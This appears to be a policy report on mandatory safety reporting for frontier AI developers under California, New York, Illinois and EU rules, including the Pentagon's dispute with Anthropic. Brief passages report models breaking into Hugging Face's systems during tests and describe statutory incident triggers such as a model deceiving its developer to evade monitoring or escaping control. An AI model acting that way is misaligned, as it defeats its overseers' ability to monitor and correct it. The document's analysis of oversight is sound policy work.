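A duty to test works badly if the company can satisfy it with a poor test. Suppose a cheap test costs 0.2 and has a 2% chance of finding the flaw. If reporting costs 15, the company loses 0.1 on average with the cheap test (0.02 × 5 − 0.2) and 0.5 with the thorough one, so it picks the cheap one. With the safe harbour, it gains 0.1 with the cheap test (0.02 × 15 − 0.2) and 0.5 with the thorough one, so it picks the thorough one. A legislature that requires testing should therefore either set a standard for the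 tests or make honest reporting less costly.

The example leaves out developers' reasons for testing other than money, which many have. It also leaves out dishonesty. A dishonest developer could find the flaw, fix it quietly and keep the whole 20. Hiding the flaw saves it 15 without a safe harbour and 5 with one, so a safe harbour reduces the temptation but doesn't remove it. Finally, the example ignores everyone outside the company. If the flaw would cost them 100, the test is worth 12 on average to the company and the public together, but a company facing a reporting cost of 15 would still skip it.

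There is disagreement over how much protection to offer developers that report. Kolt and colleagues suggest copying safe harbours from environmental and financial law. OpenAI's blueprint opposes "blanket safe harbors" from liability for severe harms, and Anthropic says that following federal rules should not by itself protect a company from claims under state law. A narrow safe harbour could waive fines for what a developer reports but still let victims sue, which would satisfy both companies. But if lawsuits make up most of the cost of 15, waiving the fines might not bring it below 10.

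### Cost, secrecy and competition

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed two California laws on AI auditing in September 2026. It said the laws would create a separate Californian system while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The same objection applies to mandatory reporting, because if a developer has to report one accident to several states, the federal government and the EU, on different forms and by different deadlines, its safety staff have less time to deal with the accident.

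The expense of a single report is easier to defend. Anthropic's proposal would cover only developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. If a company with $500 million in annual revenue spent $5 million a year on reporting, that would be 1% of its revenue. Smaller companies would pay nothing until they grew, though Khan warns that audits and government evaluations could act as a "tollbooth" for a startup about to join the frontier.

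Congress could resolve conflicts between state rules through preemption, meaning a single federal law that displaces them. But Khan points out that if Congress cancelled the state laws before the federal system was working, developers would temporarily be subject to neither. It would be safer for Congress to let companies file one form everywhere and leave the state laws in force until federal officials were ready to enforce a replacement.

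Leaks are a more serious worry. A report that explains how a model helped design a pathogen could help someone else do the same, and a report on training methods would interest any competitor. Kolt and colleagues reply that reports can leave out some details. An incident report could describe what the model did without describing how the company built it, and the developer could report biological dangers only to the officials who handle them. Anthropic proposes exempting incident reports from public-records laws. This would stop attackers from getting the reports by requesting them, but it wouldn't stop spies. It would also keep the reports from journalists, so the public would have to rely more on the officials who hold them.

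Those officials may not understand what they receive. Kolt and colleagues say a recipient needs secure systems, technical skill, the resources and legal power to respond, and enough independence to act impartially, and that governments still have to develop this combination. OpenAI's blueprint makes a similar point about the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models. It proposes faster hiring, higher pay and temporary government jobs for AI researchers, with new duties introduced only as the office becomes able to handle them.

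Mandatory reporting shouldn't wait until officials are experts, because they can't become experts on models they know nothing about. A small team could start with a few large developers. Khan counts roughly five frontier laboratories and thinks a government-run assessment might be quicker to set up than a new industry of private assessors. But if the agency never gets enough staff, the companies' reports will go unread.

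American companies can also object that mandatory reporting violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed rules requiring businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled that part of a California law was probably unconstitutional because it made social media companies report how they defined and handled content such as hate speech. These cases suggest that a duty to report test scores and accidents would be easier to defend in court than a duty to give an opinion on how dangerous a model is. But a developer's account of how it judged a risk, which may be the most useful part of a report, is partly opinion.

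In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government could owe a company compensation for revealing trade secrets that the law had promised to keep confidential, but not for using information that the company had handed over knowing it might be disclosed. A reporting law is therefore easier to defend in court if it states from the start who will see which information.

Critics object that reporting would slow American developers while their Chinese competitors carried on. This objection is stronger against licensing or compulsory testing before release, since both can delay a model for weeks. Reporting mainly takes staff time, though some of it is the time of safety researchers, who are in short supply. Supporters say reporting would instead help the United States compete. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, argues that a technical lead will matter little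 if people don't trust AI enough to use it (Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). That may be true, but nobody has shown that customers trust a model more because its maker files reports with a government agency.

The last objection, from people who want stricter rules, is that a reporting law could make an unsafe company look safe if the public assumes that officials are watching. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California's law gives the state no systematic way to check that companies keep their commitments, so enforcement would have to depend on news reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. California has since passed a law on designating independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess AI developers' safety measures, which begins to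 fill the gap.

Reports are also useful before anyone audits them, because a company that says nothing can't be caught in an error. METR could challenge Anthropic's August risk report because Anthropic had put a figure in writing. A false report does some harm while people believe it, but it also gives investigators a specific claim to test and, if the law forbids false statements, gives prosecutors grounds for a charge.

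### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The fear that officials might use safety reports against companies they dislike is no longer hypothetical, since the US government spent much of 2026 in court over its treatment of Anthropic. The company had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* recounts that the Pentagon demanded the right to any lawful use of Claude. Anthropic refused to let the military use it for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

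President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded on 27 February and 3 March by designating Anthropic a "supply chain risk". They told every federal agency to permanently stop using its products, and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these measures and calls the record of evidence the government produced to justify them "slim".

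Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. It won in California in August. The law in that case defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The judge held that a company enforcing limits in its contract in good faith did not fit that description. The judge also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

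Anthropic lost the second case in September, in a federal appeals court in Washington. The law in that case covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product, and two of the three judges held that manipulation doesn't require a bad motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that they had "no reason to doubt" that the company meant well, but thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to refuse military tasks. They also rejected the claim of retaliation. The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its own systems and bar contractors from using it in their Pentagon work, but does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government.

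In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, saying the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

The Pentagon's side has a reasonable argument. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that judges should be able to review national security claims, but says the California decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of a vital product. A customer is surely entitled to stop buying from a supplier it can't rely on. But that argument doesn't justify making a contractor with no military use for Claude stop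 using it too, as the February and March orders did.

The Pentagon acted without any safety report, so keeping reports from government would not have protected Anthropic. The case still shows a risk of reporting, because the appeals court relied partly on the company's own admission that it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. The court also cited occasions when Claude had refused government requests, even though Anthropic had later resolved them. Developers describe such training and refusals in safety reports, where refusing to help with a dangerous task is normally a good result. Officials who wanted to punish a company could read the same passage as proof that its product was unreliable, and a company that expected this would write as little as possible.

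The two rulings also show how much depends on a law's wording. Anthropic won under a statute that referred to an adversary and lost under one that referred to any person. A reporting law could specify what agencies may do with the reports and forbid them to use the contents for purchasing decisions or unrelated investigations. Anthropic's framework offers several limits on the agency that would enforce its proposal. The agency might have to go to court to impose a penalty, could act only on a fixed list of violations, and would have to treat equally capable models alike.

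Reports from every developer could even help a company that officials had singled out. If its competitors had reported models with the same abilities and refusals, the company could ask a judge why the government had acted against it alone. A law that kept the reports confidential would have to provide a way for the company to bring them before a court.

### How the main positions moved

OpenAI's position changed a good deal between June and September 2026. Its June blueprint called for yearly outside audits, whistleblower protection and incident reports limited to models already in use, all under a federal law that would displace state laws on the same risks. By September its models had broken into Hugging Face during tests, and Lehane wrote that companies should promptly notify any organisation whose security their models bypassed during development or evaluation. OpenAI had also sought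 this change in California.

In the same post, Lehane backed four California bills, including some that OpenAI had earlier declined to endorse, and attributed the change to the recent jump in AI capabilities. Later that month, OpenAI supported the mandatory outside audits in the FRONTIER Act, but not the bill as a whole. This was the first time the company had endorsed a federal requirement for third parties to assess developers' work, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

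In December 2025 Anthropic said it had endorsed SB 53 because the law required openness and incident reports while leaving developers free to choose their own safety measures. By June 2026 the company wanted more than this. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* states that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient" and calls for a law that would let government block or deter dangerous releases. Anthropic would let Congress override state laws only with a federal law at least as strong as its own proposal. OpenAI's June blueprint, by contrast, ruled out a power to block releases.

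Companies that ask for regulation invite suspicion. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance or using frightening scenarios as marketing. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* argued that OpenAI had both real safety concerns and business motives, since compulsory testing before release would favour rich companies and could shut cheap Chinese models out of the American market. Reporting gives large companies much less of an advantage than testing does, because it costs less and doesn't delay releases. Anthropic also kept asking for the government to have the power to block models while it was fighting the Pentagon in court, which is hard to explain as simple self-interest.

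The Trump administration has preferred voluntary arrangements. In a June 2026 executive order, it asked developers to give agencies access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before a wider release, and stated that the order created no licensing requirement. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early draft would have made this access compulsory. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that giving officials a say in who gets early access to models could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. A voluntary scheme can also be misused politically, perhaps more easily than a mandatory one, since no statute limits what officials may do with what they learn.

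The Accord followed in September, and on 3 December officials and the signatories added dates. The companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the month and to aim for a board committee to review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These promises are firmer than those in the original text, but they still don't require companies to send the auditor's findings to government.

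Safety groups generally support reporting but think it doesn't go far enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a federal standard stronger than SB 53, and Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK told CBS News that companies probably won't protect the public adequately unless government steps in. Others have backed reporting as a first step that Republicans could accept. The Alliance for Secure AI and the AI Policy Network praised Moran's bill. The network's president said it would give government a "reliable window" into dangerous capabilities without dictating how companies innovate.

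By the autumn, reporting had become one of the less controversial ideas in Congress. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said that both large developers and safety advocates supported disclosure and outside audits, and that a proposal to displace state laws drew the most opposition (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). After the midterm elections, the debate moved on to stronger government powers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal proposals that would let government block dangerous models without overriding stricter state laws. In June, Axios had judged Anthropic's ideas to be far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

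### What a report does not authorise

A report gives information about a risk to officials whom the public can influence. They can then question the company, warn others or propose a law. But officials do not accept the risk on the public's behalf by receiving a report, just as a planning office does not approve a building by receiving an application. If legitimacy requires permission from the people exposed to a danger, or from someone who answers to them, filing a report doesn't provide it.

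A company might present its report to government as a form of approval. After an accident, it could say that the government had known about the danger for months and had not objected. But the officials might have judged the risk acceptable, lacked any power to object or never read the report. OpenAI's blueprint could lead to this confusion even with compulsory testing, because a release could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. A law could reduce the problem by stating that receiving a report is not approval, and by requiring the agency to publish whether it has reviewed each report.

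Reporting makes officials more accountable. Once they receive a report, they can no longer truthfully say that they didn't know, so a legislature can ask what they did about it and voters can remove the politicians in charge. But this requires someone outside the agency to know that the report exists. Moran's 48-hour rule would at least inform some members of Congress, although voters might still hear nothing.

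A release has public authority behind it only if some public body can refuse it. The three bills in Congress would create such a body, which would use developers' reports as evidence for its decisions. If a company only has to report, it still decides whether to release and remains responsible for what follows.

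## Who must report, and what routine reports contain

A reporting law has to identify the companies it covers, usually before anyone knows which models are dangerous. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used training computation as the test. Developers had to report on any model that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (such as multiplying two numbers) to train. No publicly known model had used that much at the time, so in practice the rule concerned the next generation of models.

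Engineers estimate the computation used to train a language model as six times the number of parameters (its adjustable values) times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) it learns from. A model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold.

The order required developers to tell the federal government about current and planned training, who held a model's weights (its parameters after training), how they protected those weights from theft, and how the model performed in tests for dangerous abilities. The reporting threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those clusters too. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports,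 but had not adopted it when President Trump revoked the order four months later.

California, New York and Illinois all use the 10^26 threshold from the revoked order, but none of them kept its lower threshold for biology. Their laws also cover only general-purpose models, so they don't cover a tool built solely to design proteins, however much computation it used.

### Computation, revenue, capability or designation

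Computation is a convenient test because a developer can calculate it before training begins, and outsiders can roughly check it from the chips and time used. But it is a poor guide to danger when a developer trains efficiently. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the American threshold. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that DeepSeek's latest models would fall outside California's law, even though CAISI had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

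Developers can also copy a large model's abilities cheaply by training a small model on its answers, which is called distillation. The version of New York's law that legislators passed in June 2025 covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million to train. Other models were covered if their training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The governor then negotiated amendments that replaced these tests with California's, removing the clause on distillation.

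Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, had the opposite complaint. It warned that using computing costs to flag risky models could be overinclusive, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law*. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations now, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The complaint will probably become more valid over time, since many of the models covered by then may be unremarkable.

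Lawmakers use revenue thresholds to spare small companies the paperwork. Revenue measures what a company can afford, but it has little to do with how capable the company's model is. A startup can raise billions of dollars and train a frontier model before it sells anything. Anthropic's proposal for federal law would cover that startup, because the proposal also counts spending on AI research.

A capability threshold ties the duty to report directly to what makes a model dangerous. A law could cover, for example, any model that gives a novice real help in making a biological weapon. But the rule would depend on testing, so a company that tested carelessly would find nothing and would not have to report. A developer also couldn't tell in advance whether it would have to comply.

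The remaining option is to let an agency designate particular models or companies. It could designate an efficient model like DeepSeek-V3 once the model's abilities became clear, but it would need staff skilled enough to recognize them. Companies would want fixed criteria and a right of appeal. Few developers will be comfortable giving officials broad discretion to designate them after the Pentagon designated Anthropic, even though it did so under a different kind of law.

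The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2025), whose report preceded SB 53, thought computation was the most attractive way to measure a model by its cost, but best used alongside other measures. It was wary of tests based on the developer's size, but California's legislature paired computation with revenue anyway. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. Under the law, it should prefer tests that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Computation meets all three criteria better than capability does, so cheap but capable models may stay uncovered for some time.

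### California's SB 53

The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), took effect in January 2026 and defines two groups of companies. A "frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and other changes to the model, but not the computation a finished model uses to answer questions. The company must have used, or intend to use, that much computation itself, so a startup that lightly adapts someone else's large model doesn't qualify. A "large frontier developer" also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year from any source, including advertising.

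A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it approaches ten matters. Several concern the models: how the company decides that a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, and how it protects unreleased weights. Others concern the company's procedures, including its use of outside assessors and its response to incidents. The law doesn't prescribe the right approach, so a company could arguably satisfy the item on outside assessors by explaining that it rarely uses them.

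California's law also does not say how likely a catastrophe must be before a company has to act. It defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The legislature left each developer to decide how high a probability to tolerate, although this is the decision a company's board has the weakest claim to make.

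The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its justification within 30 days. Without this requirement, a developer could weaken a commitment unannounced. *Silent Revision* (2026) sets out to measure undisclosed changes in developers' frameworks.

Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must give the company's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. It can include all this in the longer document that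 companies already publish with a new model, often called a system card.

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies. These summaries cover a period that release reports miss. OpenAI finished GPT-6.1 Astra and then held it back, so SB 53 required no transparency report for it. If OpenAI had used the model extensively in its own work, the confidential summary would have been the state's only routine source of information about the danger. But the duty is to summarise "any assessment", so a developer that made none in a quarter would seem to have nothing to send.

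A developer may redact anything it publishes to remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security or public safety. It must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of material it removed and why, and it must keep the full version for five years. The law does not require it to send the full version to the state.

### Where SB 53 reaches internal safety boards

SB 53 doesn't require a safety board, though two of the framework's ten items are related. One concerns the company's "internal governance practices" for making sure it follows its own procedures. The other concerns how the company reviews risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. A company whose chief executive makes every such decision alone could comply by describing that arrangement.

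The law has more effect on a company that promises more in its published framework. Suppose the framework says that a committee of directors reviews every release. If managers release a model without telling the committee, the company has failed to comply with its framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty. The law turns a procedure that the company could previously have skipped without legal consequences into an obligation.

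Companies can undo much of this through careful drafting. A framework that says the committee "may" review a release does not commit the company to a review, and OpenAI used that verb in November 2026 to describe its advisory group's role in safety determinations. Companies can also keep their stronger promises in a voluntary policy separate from the legal document, and OpenAI and Anthropic already separate the two. A board whose powers appear only in the voluntary policy has much less legal backing, although SB 53 forbids a company from making materially false or misleading statements anywhere about how it manages catastrophic risk.

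SB 53 also requires large developers to give safety staff an anonymous way to report serious dangers, and to share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Anyone accused in a report does not receive it. A director could then learn of a warning that an executive had dismissed.

### New York and Illinois

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now largely follows California's law. The governor signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The two laws use the same computation and revenue thresholds and list the same ten items for the framework.

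The differences between New York's and California's requirements are small but not trivial. A framework in New York must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each item, while one in California must describe how the company "approaches" it. New York's wording seems to require more of the actual procedure and leave less room for a statement of philosophy, though a court would have to decide how much more it requires. In New York, a developer that wants to report on internal use less often than every three months needs the agreement of a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. That office can also write rules that add reporting requirements, so New York could require better reports without passing another law.

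New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement and renew it at least every two years. The statement lists the company's name, offices, contacts for official questions and main owners. A private company must list everyone who holds 5% or more, while a publicly traded company must list only owners of 50% or more.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which became law in July 2026, repeats the same core requirements and adds an audit. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to check whether it has complied with the law's framework and reporting duties. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the law, though the company can require the auditor to read them on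 company premises and take no notes away.

The auditor then writes a report on whether the company has substantially complied, where it fell short and how it could improve. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Officials who request more detail still receive a redacted version.

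The audit must include a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out its duties. This requirement comes closer than anything else in the three state laws to testing an internal safety board. An auditor who takes "empowerment" seriously would have to ask whether the people named in the framework can actually stop anything. The Future of Life Institute couldn't answer that question about Google DeepMind.

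The audit still checks only compliance, so a company that set a very lax threshold for dangerous abilities and followed it faithfully should pass. The auditor does not have to decide whether the threshold was sensible or the model was safe. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) noted in July that no other US AI law required a third-party audit. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have the federal government license the auditors, and Virginia has told its officials to study a similar system.

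Illinois also requires developers to make the risk summaries in their transparency reports machine-readable. This would let researchers compare dozens of reports automatically, provided the companies used the same categories.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, compares the three laws and defends their common design. Bailey thinks mandatory transparency holds developers to their safety commitments and is the right place to start, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. His argument is sound to the extent that the commitments are specific, since a state can hold a company to "we will not release a model that fails this test" much more easily than to "we take a rigorous approach to testing".

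### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above that threshold by June 2025. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above it poses "systemic risk", meaning that the model is capable enough for its failures or misuse to do large-scale harm across the EU. The developer can argue that its model is an exception.

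The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold. The Act lists factors for it to consider, including the model's size, training data, results on tests of ability, and number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. DeepSeek-V3 was below even the European threshold, but the Commission could still designate a model like it, which no American state could do. The Act has no revenue threshold.

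A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the computation threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission can therefore receive notice before training has finished. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

The Act gives little detail on how to do these things, so the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, provides it. Signing the code is voluntary and gives a company a recognised way to show compliance. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must still satisfy the Act by other means.

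Under the code, a developer writes a safety and security framework and gives the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of adopting it. The framework sets out tiers of risk, the measures that each tier triggers, and why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. In it, the developer also estimates when its models will reach a higher tier, which lets officials prepare before a dangerous model exists.

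The model report is the most demanding routine document in any of these systems. The AI Office should normally have it by the time the model goes on sale. In it, the developer describes how it built the model and how people will use it, including inside the company. The developer also explains why it decided to go ahead and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. The report includes evaluation results, with at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and reports from outside evaluators. For its most capable models, the developer generally has to update the report at least every six months. The public gets much less, since under the code developers have to publish summaries only where they help to manage the risk.

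The code also goes further than California's SB 53 by setting some requirements for company governance, which SB 53 only requires companies to describe. Signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risk to their directors or another suitably independent body, and give those responsible adequate staff, money and information.

| Regime | Who reports | What they report | When | To whom |
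|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Framework; transparency report; internal-use summaries | In force since January 2026; yearly review, at release, and every three months | The public; summaries go confidentially to the Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, with a framework "in detail"; statement of owners and contacts | From January 2027; statement at least every two years | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services |
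| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | As in California | As in California; statement of owners and contacts; independent audit | Statement yearly from 2027; framework and yearly audit from 2028 | The public; the emergency management agency; the attorney general |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of models above 10^25 operations, or designated by the Commission; no revenue line | Notification; framework; model report | Within two weeks; within five business days of adoption; by release, then updates | The AI Office; public summaries where needed |

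*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, makes a similar comparison. It finds broad agreement on the outline of regulation but disagreement on definitions and scope, and warns that these two issues have often held up legislation. The tenfold gap between 10^25 and 10^26 is one such disagreement.

### Two developers in California

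Halden and Marlow are two invented companies. Each has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and offers it to customers in California. Halden had revenue of $2 billion last year and Marlow had $200 million. This year, each releases one new model in March and a substantially modified version in September. Halden already has a framework, and its annual review in June leads to a material change. Neither company has a critical safety incident.

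| Document | Halden ($2 billion) | Marlow ($200 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | One revised version, published with a justification within 30 days | None |
| Transparency reports | Two, with the basic facts and summaries of risk assessments | Two, with the basic facts only |
| Internal-use summaries | Four, sent confidentially to the state | None |
| Total for the year | Seven: three public and four confidential | Two, both public |

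Marlow's two documents need not mention risk, though Marlow may not make false statements about catastrophic risk. If its model can help someone make a pathogen, the March report could list the languages the model supports and omit the danger. Marlow would still have to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, as Halden would.

Suppose Marlow's new model brings in $900 million by December. Marlow's duties still don't change until January, because the law bases them on revenue from the previous calendar year. By then the model will have been on sale for about nine months and will have far more customers than Marlow had at launch.

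European rules would treat the two companies much more alike. If both sold their models there, both would have to notify the Commission, because each model was trained with well over 10^25 operations. If both had signed the code, they would also have to send the AI Office a framework and a full model report, though the code allows the smallest companies some simplifications. Officials in Brussels could then read Marlow's reasons for thinking its model safe, which officials in Sacramento could not do because California law doesn't require Marlow to submit them.

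That may be a fair trade for California. Four confidential summaries and a framework could take a sizeable share of a small safety team's time. But the tests are the expense that most needs justifying, and a company that can pay for 10^26 operations of training can presumably pay someone to write up the results. A lighter rule could require Marlow to publish its risk results at release, but not to submit quarterly summaries.

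### How much detail a report needs

Halden's transparency reports could still tell readers very little. SB 53 asks for "summaries" and sets no minimum length, list of tests or format.

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a paper addressed to a leading AI conference, explains what readers need in order to check the kind of claim these reports contain. For example, to check a claim that a model refuses 99% of jailbreak attempts (prompts designed to get around its safeguards), a reader would need the prompts, the written principles the model was trained on, the rules for scoring an answer as a refusal, and the exact version of the model. According to the paper, developers typically withhold the prompts and leave out the scoring rules.

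A report that a safeguard blocks 99% of attacks can also be less reassuring than it seems. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of working, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once. The risk depends on how many attempts an attacker can make before the company notices, so a useful report would include that number too.

The number of tests matters just as much. Suppose a company reports that its model never helped with a dangerous request in testing. If it tested 30 requests, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 10%; if it tested 3,000, the rate is probably below 0.1%. Statisticians get this rough upper limit by dividing three by the number of tests. The company could truthfully report no failures in either case. Adding the number of tests would take one line and would not help an attacker.

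An official also needs to know what would have changed the company's decision. Outsiders can't disprove a report that says only "we judged the risk acceptable". If the company writes that novices completed an eighth of the steps in making a pathogen, and that it would have withheld the model had they completed more than a fifth, an expert can question both the measurement and the limit. The EU code similarly requires companies to state the conditions under which their reasoning would no longer hold.

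Besides the danger of leaks, more detailed reports take longer to write, and readers can miss the one result that matters in a 300-page filing. It is better to publish a short report with the numbers and send officials the sensitive material separately. The EU code does roughly this. California's law does this only for internal use, and even then officials get only a summary. Singer and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make in implementing the law.

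### The quality of filings in 2026

The evidence so far comes mostly from published frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. This is some evidence that the laws are working, since the companies had previously been free to write as little as they liked. But the institute judged that the frameworks still had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who makes the decisions.

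The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the research written for governments, reached similar conclusions in February. Unlike risk management in aviation and nuclear power, companies' frameworks typically set no explicit numerical limit on risk. They also focus on a few kinds of danger and give less attention to others, such as unlawful surveillance. The report called the frameworks' effectiveness uncertain. Few outsiders had assessed whether companies followed them, partly because most frameworks were recent, little information was public and no standard external audit existed.

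Both reviews judge what the frameworks contain, which is easier than judging whether companies follow them. METR's work on Anthropic's August risk report remains the best public check on the accuracy of a particular document. That work depended on the report's private version, which no American state requires a developer to hand over.

Nobody outside government can yet judge how good the confidential summaries on internal use are. From January 2027 California must publish an anonymised yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, but the law requires no such report on the summaries. The public would therefore have no routine way to find out whether the four summaries a developer sends the state each year contain thorough analysis or only brief reassurance.

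## Incident reports and what triggers them

A developer that sends the state a summary every three months could have an accident the day after filing one and not disclose it until the next. Incident reports shorten that wait. Legislators writing an incident rule must list the events that count and decide whether someone must already have been harmed. They must also decide whether the rule covers models in training or internal use, when the reporting deadline starts, how long the company has and what it must tell officials. If the list omits an event, the company doesn't have to report it, however strict the rest of the rule is.

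### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a critical safety incident as any of four events:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
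- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". This doesn't count if it happens during an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour.

Under this law, deception is the only trigger that can apply before anyone is harmed. If spies copied a model's weights and nobody got hurt, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft. A catastrophic risk comes true only if a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon such as a pathogen, escaped its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

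Legislators narrowed the definition of an incident while considering the bill. A California State Assembly analysis lists an amendment limiting some categories to incidents that result in harm. The San Francisco Public Press reported that lawmakers had weakened the provision on hacking.

A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Read literally, the 24-hour rule applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. A developer that had lost control of a model and expected it to kill someone the next day might therefore have no duty to warn anyone beforehand, unless the model had also deceived the developer.

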